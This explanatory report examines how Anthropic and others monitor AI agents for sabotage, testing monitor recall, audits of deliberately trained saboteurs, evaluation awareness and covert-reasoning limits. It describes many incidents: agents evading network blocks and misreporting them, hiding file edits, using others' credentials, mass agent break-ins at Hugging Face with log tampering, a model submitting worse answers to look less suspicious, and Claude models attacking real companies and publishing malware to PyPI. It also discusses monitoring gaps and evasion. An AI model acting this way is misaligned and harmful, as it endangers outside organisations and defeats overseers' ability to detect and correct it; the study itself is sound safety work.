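Most of these checks start only once staff are using a model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before it opened an early version to broad internal use. This model warranted more care than its predecessors because it made a "striking leap" in scores on many standard tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and staff would give it longer tasks with less supervision.

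A day is long enough to run automated tests and read some of the results, but too short to learn how a model behaves over weeks of varied work. A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic wrote in April that data from real internal use was its main protection against being misled in this way, but a review held before broad internal use can draw on very little of that data. The review can stop a model with obvious faults, but staff still have to watch an approved model closely during its first weeks of use.

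By August, Anthropic had made review before internal deployment a regular process, though the offline monitors remain important after it.

### Turning a model's internal activity into text

A transcript contains only what a model wrote. To produce each word, the model's neural network passes long lists of numbers from one layer to the next. These lists can hold information that never appears in the transcript, but people cannot read them directly. Anthropic has developed tools that take the numbers from one point in the network and describe in text what they seem to represent, for example that the model suspects it is being tested or is looking for a way around a restriction.

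One way to train such a tool is to have another model rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must have kept. People could still misunderstand the description, though, because training could produce wording that lets the second model rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader.

Anthropic used a tool like this to examine a case in its August report. A Mythos 5 agent had to extract data from a public web page, but its instructions prohibited internet access. After the system blocked its first attempt, the agent tried again in a different form, and its reasoning text described this as a harmless connection test. Its internal activity showed that it was deliberately looking for a way past the restriction, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (凤凰网, 2026). A reviewer who had only the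 reasoning text might have accepted the agent's explanation.

A mistaken description of a model's internal activity is hard to recognise. A researcher can check an odd transcript summary against the transcript, but internal activity consists of numbers that people can't read directly. For now, the tools that produce these descriptions are best used to choose which sessions to examine more closely, or as an additional check when a model's actions don't fit its stated reasons. They might eventually help most with sandbagging, which leaves little for transcript monitors to detect.

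### What happens after a flag

When Anthropic staff confirm that a model has done something strange, they report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into it. Major problems may get a dedicated team, as happened with reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing its task. Anthropic is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a serious incident.

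That is a reasonable way to divide limited time, but it works poorly for some kinds of sabotage. A falsified experiment might look like a rare, minor failure until someone worked out which decisions had relied on it. The person sorting the reports would need to know how the result was used, which the transcript may not show.

If staff investigate, Anthropic expects them to undo the damage and search for similar actions. They might then quickly add a security fix or adjust a monitor, and change the training process over a longer period. Researchers can also use the incident to look for the underlying cause.

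In February 2026, for example, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding many disclaimers to score well on a measure meant to encourage honesty. Although this behaviour had not yet harmed anyone, Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model from before the habit appeared, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again.

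Other findings require Anthropic to contact people outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It published the cases without naming the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic plans to publish separate reports like this more often, so that readers don't have to wait for the next model release or risk report.

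As of April, Anthropic had not tested how well its investigations identified misaligned behaviour or found effective remedies. It expected them to catch blatant cases but thought they might miss subtler ones where nobody found unambiguous evidence. Even an inconclusive investigation could lead to changes in training that made later models safer.

Some agents can read and send Slack messages, so a model might also try to interfere with an investigation into its own behaviour. Anthropic thinks staff would probably notice any serious tampering, because people do most of the research into incidents and discuss some of it in person. If necessary, staff could switch to a messaging service that is harder for models to interfere with.

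### Work that the monitors do not cover

In April Anthropic acknowledged that its pipeline missed some agent use, in ways that a sufficiently perceptive model might predict, and that there were simple ways to disable monitoring. It removed the details from the public report to keep them out of search results and future training data. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the system's most important weaknesses, its answer did not include these. Anthropic therefore thought that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the gaps deliberately, and that their effect would mostly be the same as using a slightly less sensitive monitor, which would miss some bad actions by chance. This reasoning gets weaker as models get better at working out how people supervise them.

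Even when the pipeline covers traffic, it may check very little of it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that the monitors sampled at 0.2%, which gives a single suspicious turn a one in 500 chance of selection.

The same post describes an incident that monitoring could not have caught, because Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out about the helpers only because of the deleted jobs. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from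 skipping the checks. Offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this, so nobody can tell whether the deletion was an honest mistake or a misaligned action.

Gaps in monitoring matter less for a plan that must spread between many sessions. In February Anthropic argued that Claude could pass such a plan along only through code, messages and other plain text that people or monitors might see. If a large amount of information likely to cause misalignment reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, Anthropic thought at least one human operator would probably come across it. The argument gives little reassurance about harm a model can do within a single session.

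The largest gap is in use by outside customers, which Anthropic did not monitor for sabotage in February. Anthropic expected the people affected by highly consequential incidents to report a significant share of them. But a customer who received a subtly slanted analysis might never notice the slant, and Anthropic would have no flagged transcript to prompt a search.

Anthropic has since expanded its automated review of customers' conversations, but the new method is for detecting misuse by users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Following a short added instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety, Claude states whether the user may have made a harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also gives the conversation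 a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words. In tests with Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

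These figures provide little evidence about sabotage. In a misuse case, the user has the harmful aim and the model has no obvious reason to protect the user. If the model itself had misbehaved, self-assessment would rely on it to report its own conduct, so Anthropic would need another source of evidence. It is unclear whether the company now monitors customers' sessions for sabotage in any other way.

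Privacy rules also limit what Anthropic can monitor, because it cannot review transcripts it has not kept. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It says it wants to detect attacks that look harmless in any single request, including attacks that use a stolen account against the customer who owns it. The same records would make offline sabotage monitoring possible, but customers whose agreements now bar Anthropic from storing their data would lose that protection.

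When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic asks them to monitor each test as it runs, but it does not ask this of ordinary customers. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for the partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without those safeguards.

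## How well monitors catch sabotage, and whether models could hide it

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Developers can't measure recall on ordinary work, because nobody knows how many harmful cases the monitor missed. Anthropic therefore tests its monitors on transcripts that it knows contain misbehaviour. Developers also have to weigh recall against false alarms, because a monitor could achieve perfect recall by flagging everything.

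### The February 2026 tests

In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic described four small tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the supervising model that made the first check, and called them an "early pilot evaluation".

The largest test used 187 synthetic sessions with subtle attacks, in which an older model made up the results of the agent's commands. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supplied 37 sessions with simple attacks, also generated by an older model. Another 46 came from research scholars working with Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI. For the last test, Anthropic picked five real sessions where there was a good opportunity for harm and added malicious actions by hand.

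| Test material | Cases | Flagged | Lowest recall the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | About 87% |
| Simple attacks supplied by AISI | 37 | 100% | About 92% |
| Attacks supplied by the Apollo scholars | 46 | 98% | About 90% |
| Edited real sessions | 5 | 100% | About 55% |

The last column is calculated from the published results at a one-sided 95% confidence level. A supervisor with a true recall of 92% would flag all 37 of 37 cases only about 5% of the time, and one with lower recall would do so less often. The most realistic of the four tests provides the weakest evidence because it had only five cases, and a supervisor that missed nearly half of all sabotage would still get a perfect score on it about 5% of the time.

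These limits also hold only if the staged cases resemble real sabotage, which a larger sample would not guarantee. People can stage only the kinds of sabotage they have thought of, and a more capable model might produce sabotage that looks much more like ordinary work. No one had revised the five edited sessions to see whether a better-disguised version would get past the monitor, so they are a fair test only against a model that knows nothing about it.

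### Newer monitors and harder cases

By April, Anthropic had a larger set of tests for its full-context monitor. The table compares an early version of the monitor, which gave its verdict immediately, with the later version, which reasons first. In SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench, a model has to carry out a secret side task. MonitorBench is a collection of test cases for monitors.

| Test material | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
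|---|---|---|
| Malicious transcripts written by staff | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts with reasoning text | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench side tasks that Mythos Preview completed (69 cases) | 70% | 93% |
| Hard version of MonitorBench (20 cases, three runs each) | 90% | 87% |

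The later monitor did worst on the real transcripts, flagging five of seven. Seven cases are too few to show that real misbehaviour is harder to catch, since true recall could be anything above about 34%. The real transcripts also showed recklessness, which a model may not try to hide. Still, the monitor's recall was 100% on synthetic transcripts, and the difference is a good reason not to treat scores on staged transcripts as estimates of performance on real work.

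Recall was lower in some harder versions of these tests, and only 32% in one, though Anthropic considered that version less like its own system. Anthropic acknowledged that its protections rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", and that certain strategies could make recall very low if a model knew about them. Its best guess was that the monitor would flag most kinds of harmful coding session, except strategic sandbagging.

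Anthropic also tested the monitors it uses during training. They detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to raise a severe alarm. Testers then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of detected hacks so that the monitors would be less likely to detect them. One attempt lowered the detection rates, but every hack still raised the alarm. With many more attempts and more information, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considered those conditions unrealistically favourable to the model.

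### From the first flag to a person

In February Anthropic tested only the supervisor, not the model that filtered its flags. It also ran no end-to-end test, in which staff would feed a harmful session into the system and see whether the researcher at the other end recognised it.

Each stage can lose cases. Suppose the supervisor flags 91% of harmful sessions, the filter keeps 80% of those, the summary preserves the important detail in 80% of what remains, and the researcher recognises 80% of the cases that reach her. The last three figures are invented. She would then find about 47% of the harmful sessions, roughly half the share that the supervisor flagged. The calculation also leaves out sessions that no monitor reads, such as the transcripts that Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed.

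In April, Anthropic reported a simple test of the second stage, which forwarded four of five malicious transcripts mixed into a day's ordinary traffic. A sample that small supports only the claim that recall is at least about 34%. Anthropic had not run a similar test on flags from the completion-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

The August results suggest that the second stage is weaker than the first, which Mowshowitz calls "mostly excellent". The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards many true cases, including most of those in two of the tests. Some filtering is unavoidable because people read only about 50 transcripts a week.

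The losses matter less if a model misbehaves often and the filter's mistakes are random. If the second-stage filter lost 60% of true cases at random, it would have a 40% chance of passing on a single flagged act, but a more than 99% chance of passing on at least one of ten. Mowshowitz thinks random losses would probably be fine, but worries that the filter might consistently miss the same kinds of case, or that a model could learn to trick it.

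A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring pipeline and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so it did not test the monitors further.

### Why reasoning text matters

A monitor can recognise some sabotage from the action alone, such as a model switching off a security log that nobody asked it to touch. But if a model drops twenty cases from a safety experiment, it might be removing duplicates or hiding a bad result, and its reasoning text may be the only evidence of which it was doing.

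In April the completion-only monitor, which relies heavily on reasoning text, flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that testers had selected for stealthiness. It flagged 97% when testers removed direct discussion of the side task, so it doesn't depend on a model openly stating its plan. It flagged only 72% of synthetic reasoning from a model playing a misaligned character. In some of the cases it missed, the model had considered a misaligned action and then rejected it. The monitor flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic.

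Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a full and accurate account in its reasoning text, and it cites studies in which models left out important, unflattering information. It claims only that a model would find it hard to do complicated step-by-step planning about something without ever mentioning it in that text.

A model produces each token in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later passes. Similarly, a person can easily multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but would struggle to do it mentally. An elaborate plan for sabotage should therefore leave some trace in the text.

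Tests in which models answer without writing out their reasoning show roughly how hard a problem they can solve that way. On a set of mathematics problems that had not leaked into its training data, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 3.3 minutes, meaning it could solve about half of the problems that would take a person that long. That was with the problem repeated five times in the prompt. Without the repeats, the horizon was 2.4 minutes. Opus 4.5 scored about the same. With reasoning text and tools, Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a specialist hours.

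A model might also hide information in the exact wording of harmless-looking text. Anthropic tested for this by replacing Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the model had relied on a code in the wording, the paraphrase should have destroyed the code and lowered the model's scores, but the scores did not fall.

However, models do slightly better when they can process meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, before answering, so they must be doing some useful calculation that the text does not show. Anthropic believes these calculations happen almost entirely in parallel, so they could not support a long chain of reasoning.

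The argument is much stronger for complicated sabotage than for simple sabotage. Planning an escape to an outside server might take hours of reasoning, but leaving an awkward result out of a summary might take very little. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging may not need much sequential reasoning. The evidence also comes mainly from mathematics, and the company has not measured what its models can do without reasoning text across the tasks relevant to sabotage.

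### Newer models and a flaw in the training

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the same result from the paraphrase test. It also said the model's time horizon in mathematics was much longer with reasoning text than without. It published no figure for either, so outsiders can't tell from the April update how much the 3.3-minute horizon has changed.

Anthropic also disclosed in April that, because of a technical error, the code that scored about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes had access to the model's reasoning text. The model may have learned to hide its real reasoning as a result, but Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning. The error had also affected Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic had supported its case by stating that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look any particular way, so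 that argument was weaker than readers could have known.

In August, Anthropic began its argument about misalignment with the claim that its models have limited covert capabilities, meaning abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight used to evaluate and restrain them. It judged strong covert capabilities unlikely in the models the argument covered, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, but listed as a limitation that it might have underestimated them. Mowshowitz doubts the value of the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and notes that many of the later claims would fail if it were false.

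### Tests of working in secret

SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. The instructions tell the model to do this, so the test does not measure whether it would do so unprompted. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning text, and 16% when the model could not use reasoning text. The 18% rate was higher than that of other recent models.

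From these scores, Anthropic concluded that a model with similar ability and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That is reasonable if the model has to succeed repeatedly, since an 18% chance of succeeding once means about a 0.6% chance of succeeding three times in a row. It is too strong for a single act, which would succeed almost one time in five. A model can also fail by not completing the side task, so the monitor may have caught fewer than 82% of attempts. Anthropic itself did not consider the test strong evidence, but said a score above 60% would clearly be a reason for concern.

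The April results use a different measure and should not be compared with the 18%. In SHADE-Arena transcripts with long reasoning, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interpreted this as a modest but notable improvement in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. On Minimal-LinuxBench, which Anthropic considers closer to its own internal use, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below Opus, depending on the setting.

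Another test measured whether models could keep a password secret while an investigating model tried to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent models could do this reliably, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

A saboteur would also benefit from choosing when to act. When testers told Mythos Preview to attempt only side tasks that it was confident of hiding, it attempted one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate on Minimal-LinuxBench, so the first result may have been luck. Anthropic also asked models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate, because a model that misbehaved rarely enough might never do so in a test. Models could sometimes do this with outside help, but in more realistic settings they never took the action.

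These results support another part of Anthropic's case, that a model willing to attack once would probably attack repeatedly and give the monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose a model has many good opportunities and attacks on each one independently with the same small probability. Even if that probability is the one most likely to produce exactly one attack, the model will attack exactly once only about 37% of the time. Anthropic points out that it will otherwise attack either never or at least twice.

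More than half of that figure comes from cases with no attack, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Among models that did attack, about 58% would do so only once, and that share would be higher if attacks were rarer. The argument therefore depends on a misaligned model tending to attack often, which the calculation cannot show.

The tests also may not accurately measure what models can hide. The secret instructions are in the prompt, and a model may be more likely to mention them than a goal it learned during training. A model could also do badly on purpose, since a poor score would make it look safer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because it would expect to see related reasoning in the transcripts. But in one transcript from a separate test of research ability, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to choose from and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less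 suspicious.

### Whether concealment is getting easier

Models do not yet seem good at covering up what they do. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for METR, Rein (2026) notes that recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in reasoning text and logs. But he argues that if a model might be an adversary, developers should treat everything it writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display its work as carefully as other critical security systems.

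According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. This is compatible with Rein's observation, since today's models could leave plenty of evidence but less than earlier ones did.

Some people who build these models expect to be deceived. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) describes an Axios investigation in which at least 24 sources said that researchers could not control the most advanced models. One researcher said that if developers kept going until models were smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That remark is a prediction about future models. Staff may have seen unpublished results, but their testimony can't show how often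 a current model's reasoning text is misleading.

### Audits of deliberately misaligned models

Before releasing a model, Anthropic does an alignment audit, in which people and AI systems put the model in many invented situations and look for bad behaviour. To test whether these audits work, researchers train models to misbehave in known ways and ask auditors to identify them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. They told a model to commit sabotage, recorded its responses, and removed the instructions and private reasoning before training the new versions on what was left. They trained two of the saboteurs on responses the model gave when told to be subtle, and the third on responses meant to do as much damage as possible. They also used two benign versions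 for comparison.

An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. The saboteur switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the service was fixed.

A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged most of the incriminating transcripts, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of results into average scores and a summary. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline also relies on summaries, so it could lose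 evidence in a similar way.

Catching three saboteurs out of three supports a detection rate of only about 37% or more, even if future saboteurs resemble these. They probably wouldn't, because these three were overt. Nobody had trained them to conceal their actions or to behave better during an audit. Some of their actions were too destructive to pass as mistakes, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing models that underperform subtly, hide their misalignment or recognise when they are being audited. The exercise was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs stand out less.

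Earlier exercises had mostly succeeded too. In one, human investigators found the hidden objective of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model. This was the only major exercise in the February report in which researchers had worked hard to hide the bad trait. In another, an automated auditor identified seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was a model that passively sandbagged on research, a pathway on which Anthropic already rates its monitoring as weak.

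In the latest exercise in the April update, Anthropic's audit failed to detect a model trained to put bugs and flaws into code only after a certain pattern of use. The pattern was plausible in real work but did not occur in the audit or in the company's internal use at the time. The ordinary monitors did detect the harmful behaviour, and the training monitors detected the data that had caused it. This is a good reason to use several kinds of check, but it also means that a clean audit does little to rule out misbehaviour with a narrow trigger.

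### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make audit results misleading. In February Anthropic called this the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments and admitted that many of its tests were recognisably unrealistic. Opus 4.6 explicitly considered whether it was being trained or tested about as often as its predecessor did. This moderately affected its behaviour, mainly whether it cooperated with misuse or harmful instructions.

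One countermeasure is to make tests look more like real work. Anthropic gave its automated auditor the standard instructions and tools of Claude Code, based scenarios on real internal tasks, and filtered out messages that seemed artificial. By April the auditor could also let a model use real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's code and sessions from actual users.

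Researchers can also find patterns in a model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress them, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on knowing it was being tested. In Mythos Preview, suppressing these patterns modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

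This is some evidence that the model was not hiding worse behaviour. However, Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that was, and it had not used the method in its most realistic tests. For protection, Anthropic relies mainly on records of actual internal use, which reveal more about ordinary work than about the rare situations in which a model might be most likely to attempt sabotage.

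In an experiment from the August report, researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by whatever means worked. On a coding test, the trained model cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a check for cheating, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Before this training, presenting the task that way made no significant difference. A test labelled as a check for cheating would therefore have made the trained model look more honest than it was.

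Anthropic argued in August that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them "quite a bit", and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. More tests of the same kind would not address his concern, because such a model would have good reason to behave well in them.

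## What monitoring has found and what it has missed

A model may behave well when it recognises a test, so its behaviour in real work is better evidence. Monitors and staff have found a good deal of misconduct in real work, and more in tests where a model could reach real systems. In nearly every case the model was trying to finish an assigned task by means that the people who set the task would have rejected. People took between a few days and seven months to notice the misconduct.

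### Misconduct in internal use

While Anthropic's staff were trying out Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model sometimes used credentials it wasn't meant to use. Its system card describes one case in which it needed to log in to a code-hosting service, found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it without asking. The model also tried to force changes into shared code.

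Both behaviours fit part of Anthropic's definition of sabotage, since the model acted on its own and abused access inside an organisation. Neither has a known link to a later catastrophe. The forced changes come closer to having one, because they skipped review of shared code, which is one of the main protections against backdoors and damaged safety tests. A model that skips review to save time might do no harm for months and then let through a harmful change.

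Claude Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only after its 24-hour review, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. When blocked, the model sometimes looked for a workaround and occasionally searched for users' credentials. Monitors had recorded similar behaviour during training, including attempts to gain more access after being blocked.

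In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done. One version found a way to edit files that it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history, according to the model's system card. This is more worrying than the credential searches, because hiding an action suggests that it wasn't an honest mistake. Still, Anthropic saw no sign that the model had an aim beyond the task, and in April it said Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. The same update described the model as better than its predecessors at working around restrictions, so it could do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it does so less often.

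Anthropic's August 2026 report added three cases involving newer agents. In the first, agents working on a shared task stopped rival agents. In the second, described earlier, a Mythos 5 agent presented restricted network requests as harmless. In the third, agents spread a refusal through a shared notebook.

Stopping another agent is literally tampering, but whether it could count as sabotage depends on what that agent was doing, such as running a safety test or a duplicate coding job. The network requests undermined a restriction and were misrepresented to reviewers, but they have no known link to catastrophe either.

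The refusal is harder to judge because it was open, which means it was not sandbagging, and the agents may have had a good reason for it. It matters here because one agent's text changed what other agents did. Anthropic had argued in February that a plan could pass between sessions only through text that people or monitors might see. A shared notebook is that kind of text, so the case is consistent with the argument, but being able to see the notebook protects Anthropic only if somebody reads it in time.

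### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 happened at OpenAI, and it led Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software and retrieve a secret. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents looking for answers to a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

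The agents held these discussions on a message board they had improvised inside a shared service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the program didn't make the check they were trying to pass.

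Some agents read the board and did not join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning text. Another agent had doubts about attacking an outside company and paused, but went ahead after a fellow agent wrote "GO".

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
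- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and restricted what agents could do with it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

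OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning text, but it did not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But better monitors alone might not have been enough, because staff had seen part of the activity weeks earlier and nobody with the authority to stop the tests had worked out what was happening.

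### Claude's break-ins during security tests

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic started reviewing its own security tests on 23 July and stopped all of them that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest was in April. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

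All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also didn't limit where a model could look.

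In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model failed for about 1,800 actions, then came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. It downloaded user records, read chat histories and deleted an account. The model attacked the same company in three other runs. In all four, it recognised that it had reached a real system, but this never led it to stop.

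Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and wait for its target to install it. It tried many email services in order to open an account, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that the internet it was using was simulated.

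PyPI's security systems removed the software in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors checking new software for threats. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that vendor's live database.

The third case involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the run, the test environment automatically shut down the machine the model was supposed to attack. The model searched for its target and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It then scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

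The fourth incident, which the first search missed, was the oldest. In a run from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. The model detected that it could no longer do the task and tried to end the session, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried seven more times to end the session. It also got into an outsider's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model used up its token allowance, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the incident for about seven months.

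The wider search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them and found no other incidents of similar severity.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, and their reasoning text regularly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. By then, its researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, interrupted the models with questions and examined their internal activity.

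Other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the result of each action from the PyPI session, one at a time and without the rest of the session. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but its earlier actions seem to have biased its interpretation.

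Researchers reran the Mythos 5 session from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the action about 45% of the time with or without those signs. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated one. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

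Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The evidence that Mythos 5 knowingly misstated its beliefs is weaker. Tools for reading its internal activity suggested unspoken doubts in some places, but they can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic does not treat the results as decisive.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission. It answered yes in 75% of samples when researchers asked whether it was authorised, but when they asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. An explicit note forbidding access stopped the attack completely.

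The research model's decision to stop had looked like a good sign in July. But when researchers reran the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so Anthropic may have been lucky that it stopped the first time. When the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up shortly after losing its target in every rerun. Such an option is easy to add, and the early Opus 4.6 run suggests that it might have helped there too.

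Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training, but it now says that removing one set of exercises was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. The exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

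Newer models do better in tests, but they still take severely harmful actions. In 150 simulated exercises based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages are not estimates of how often the models would do this in ordinary work.

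### The UK institute's test

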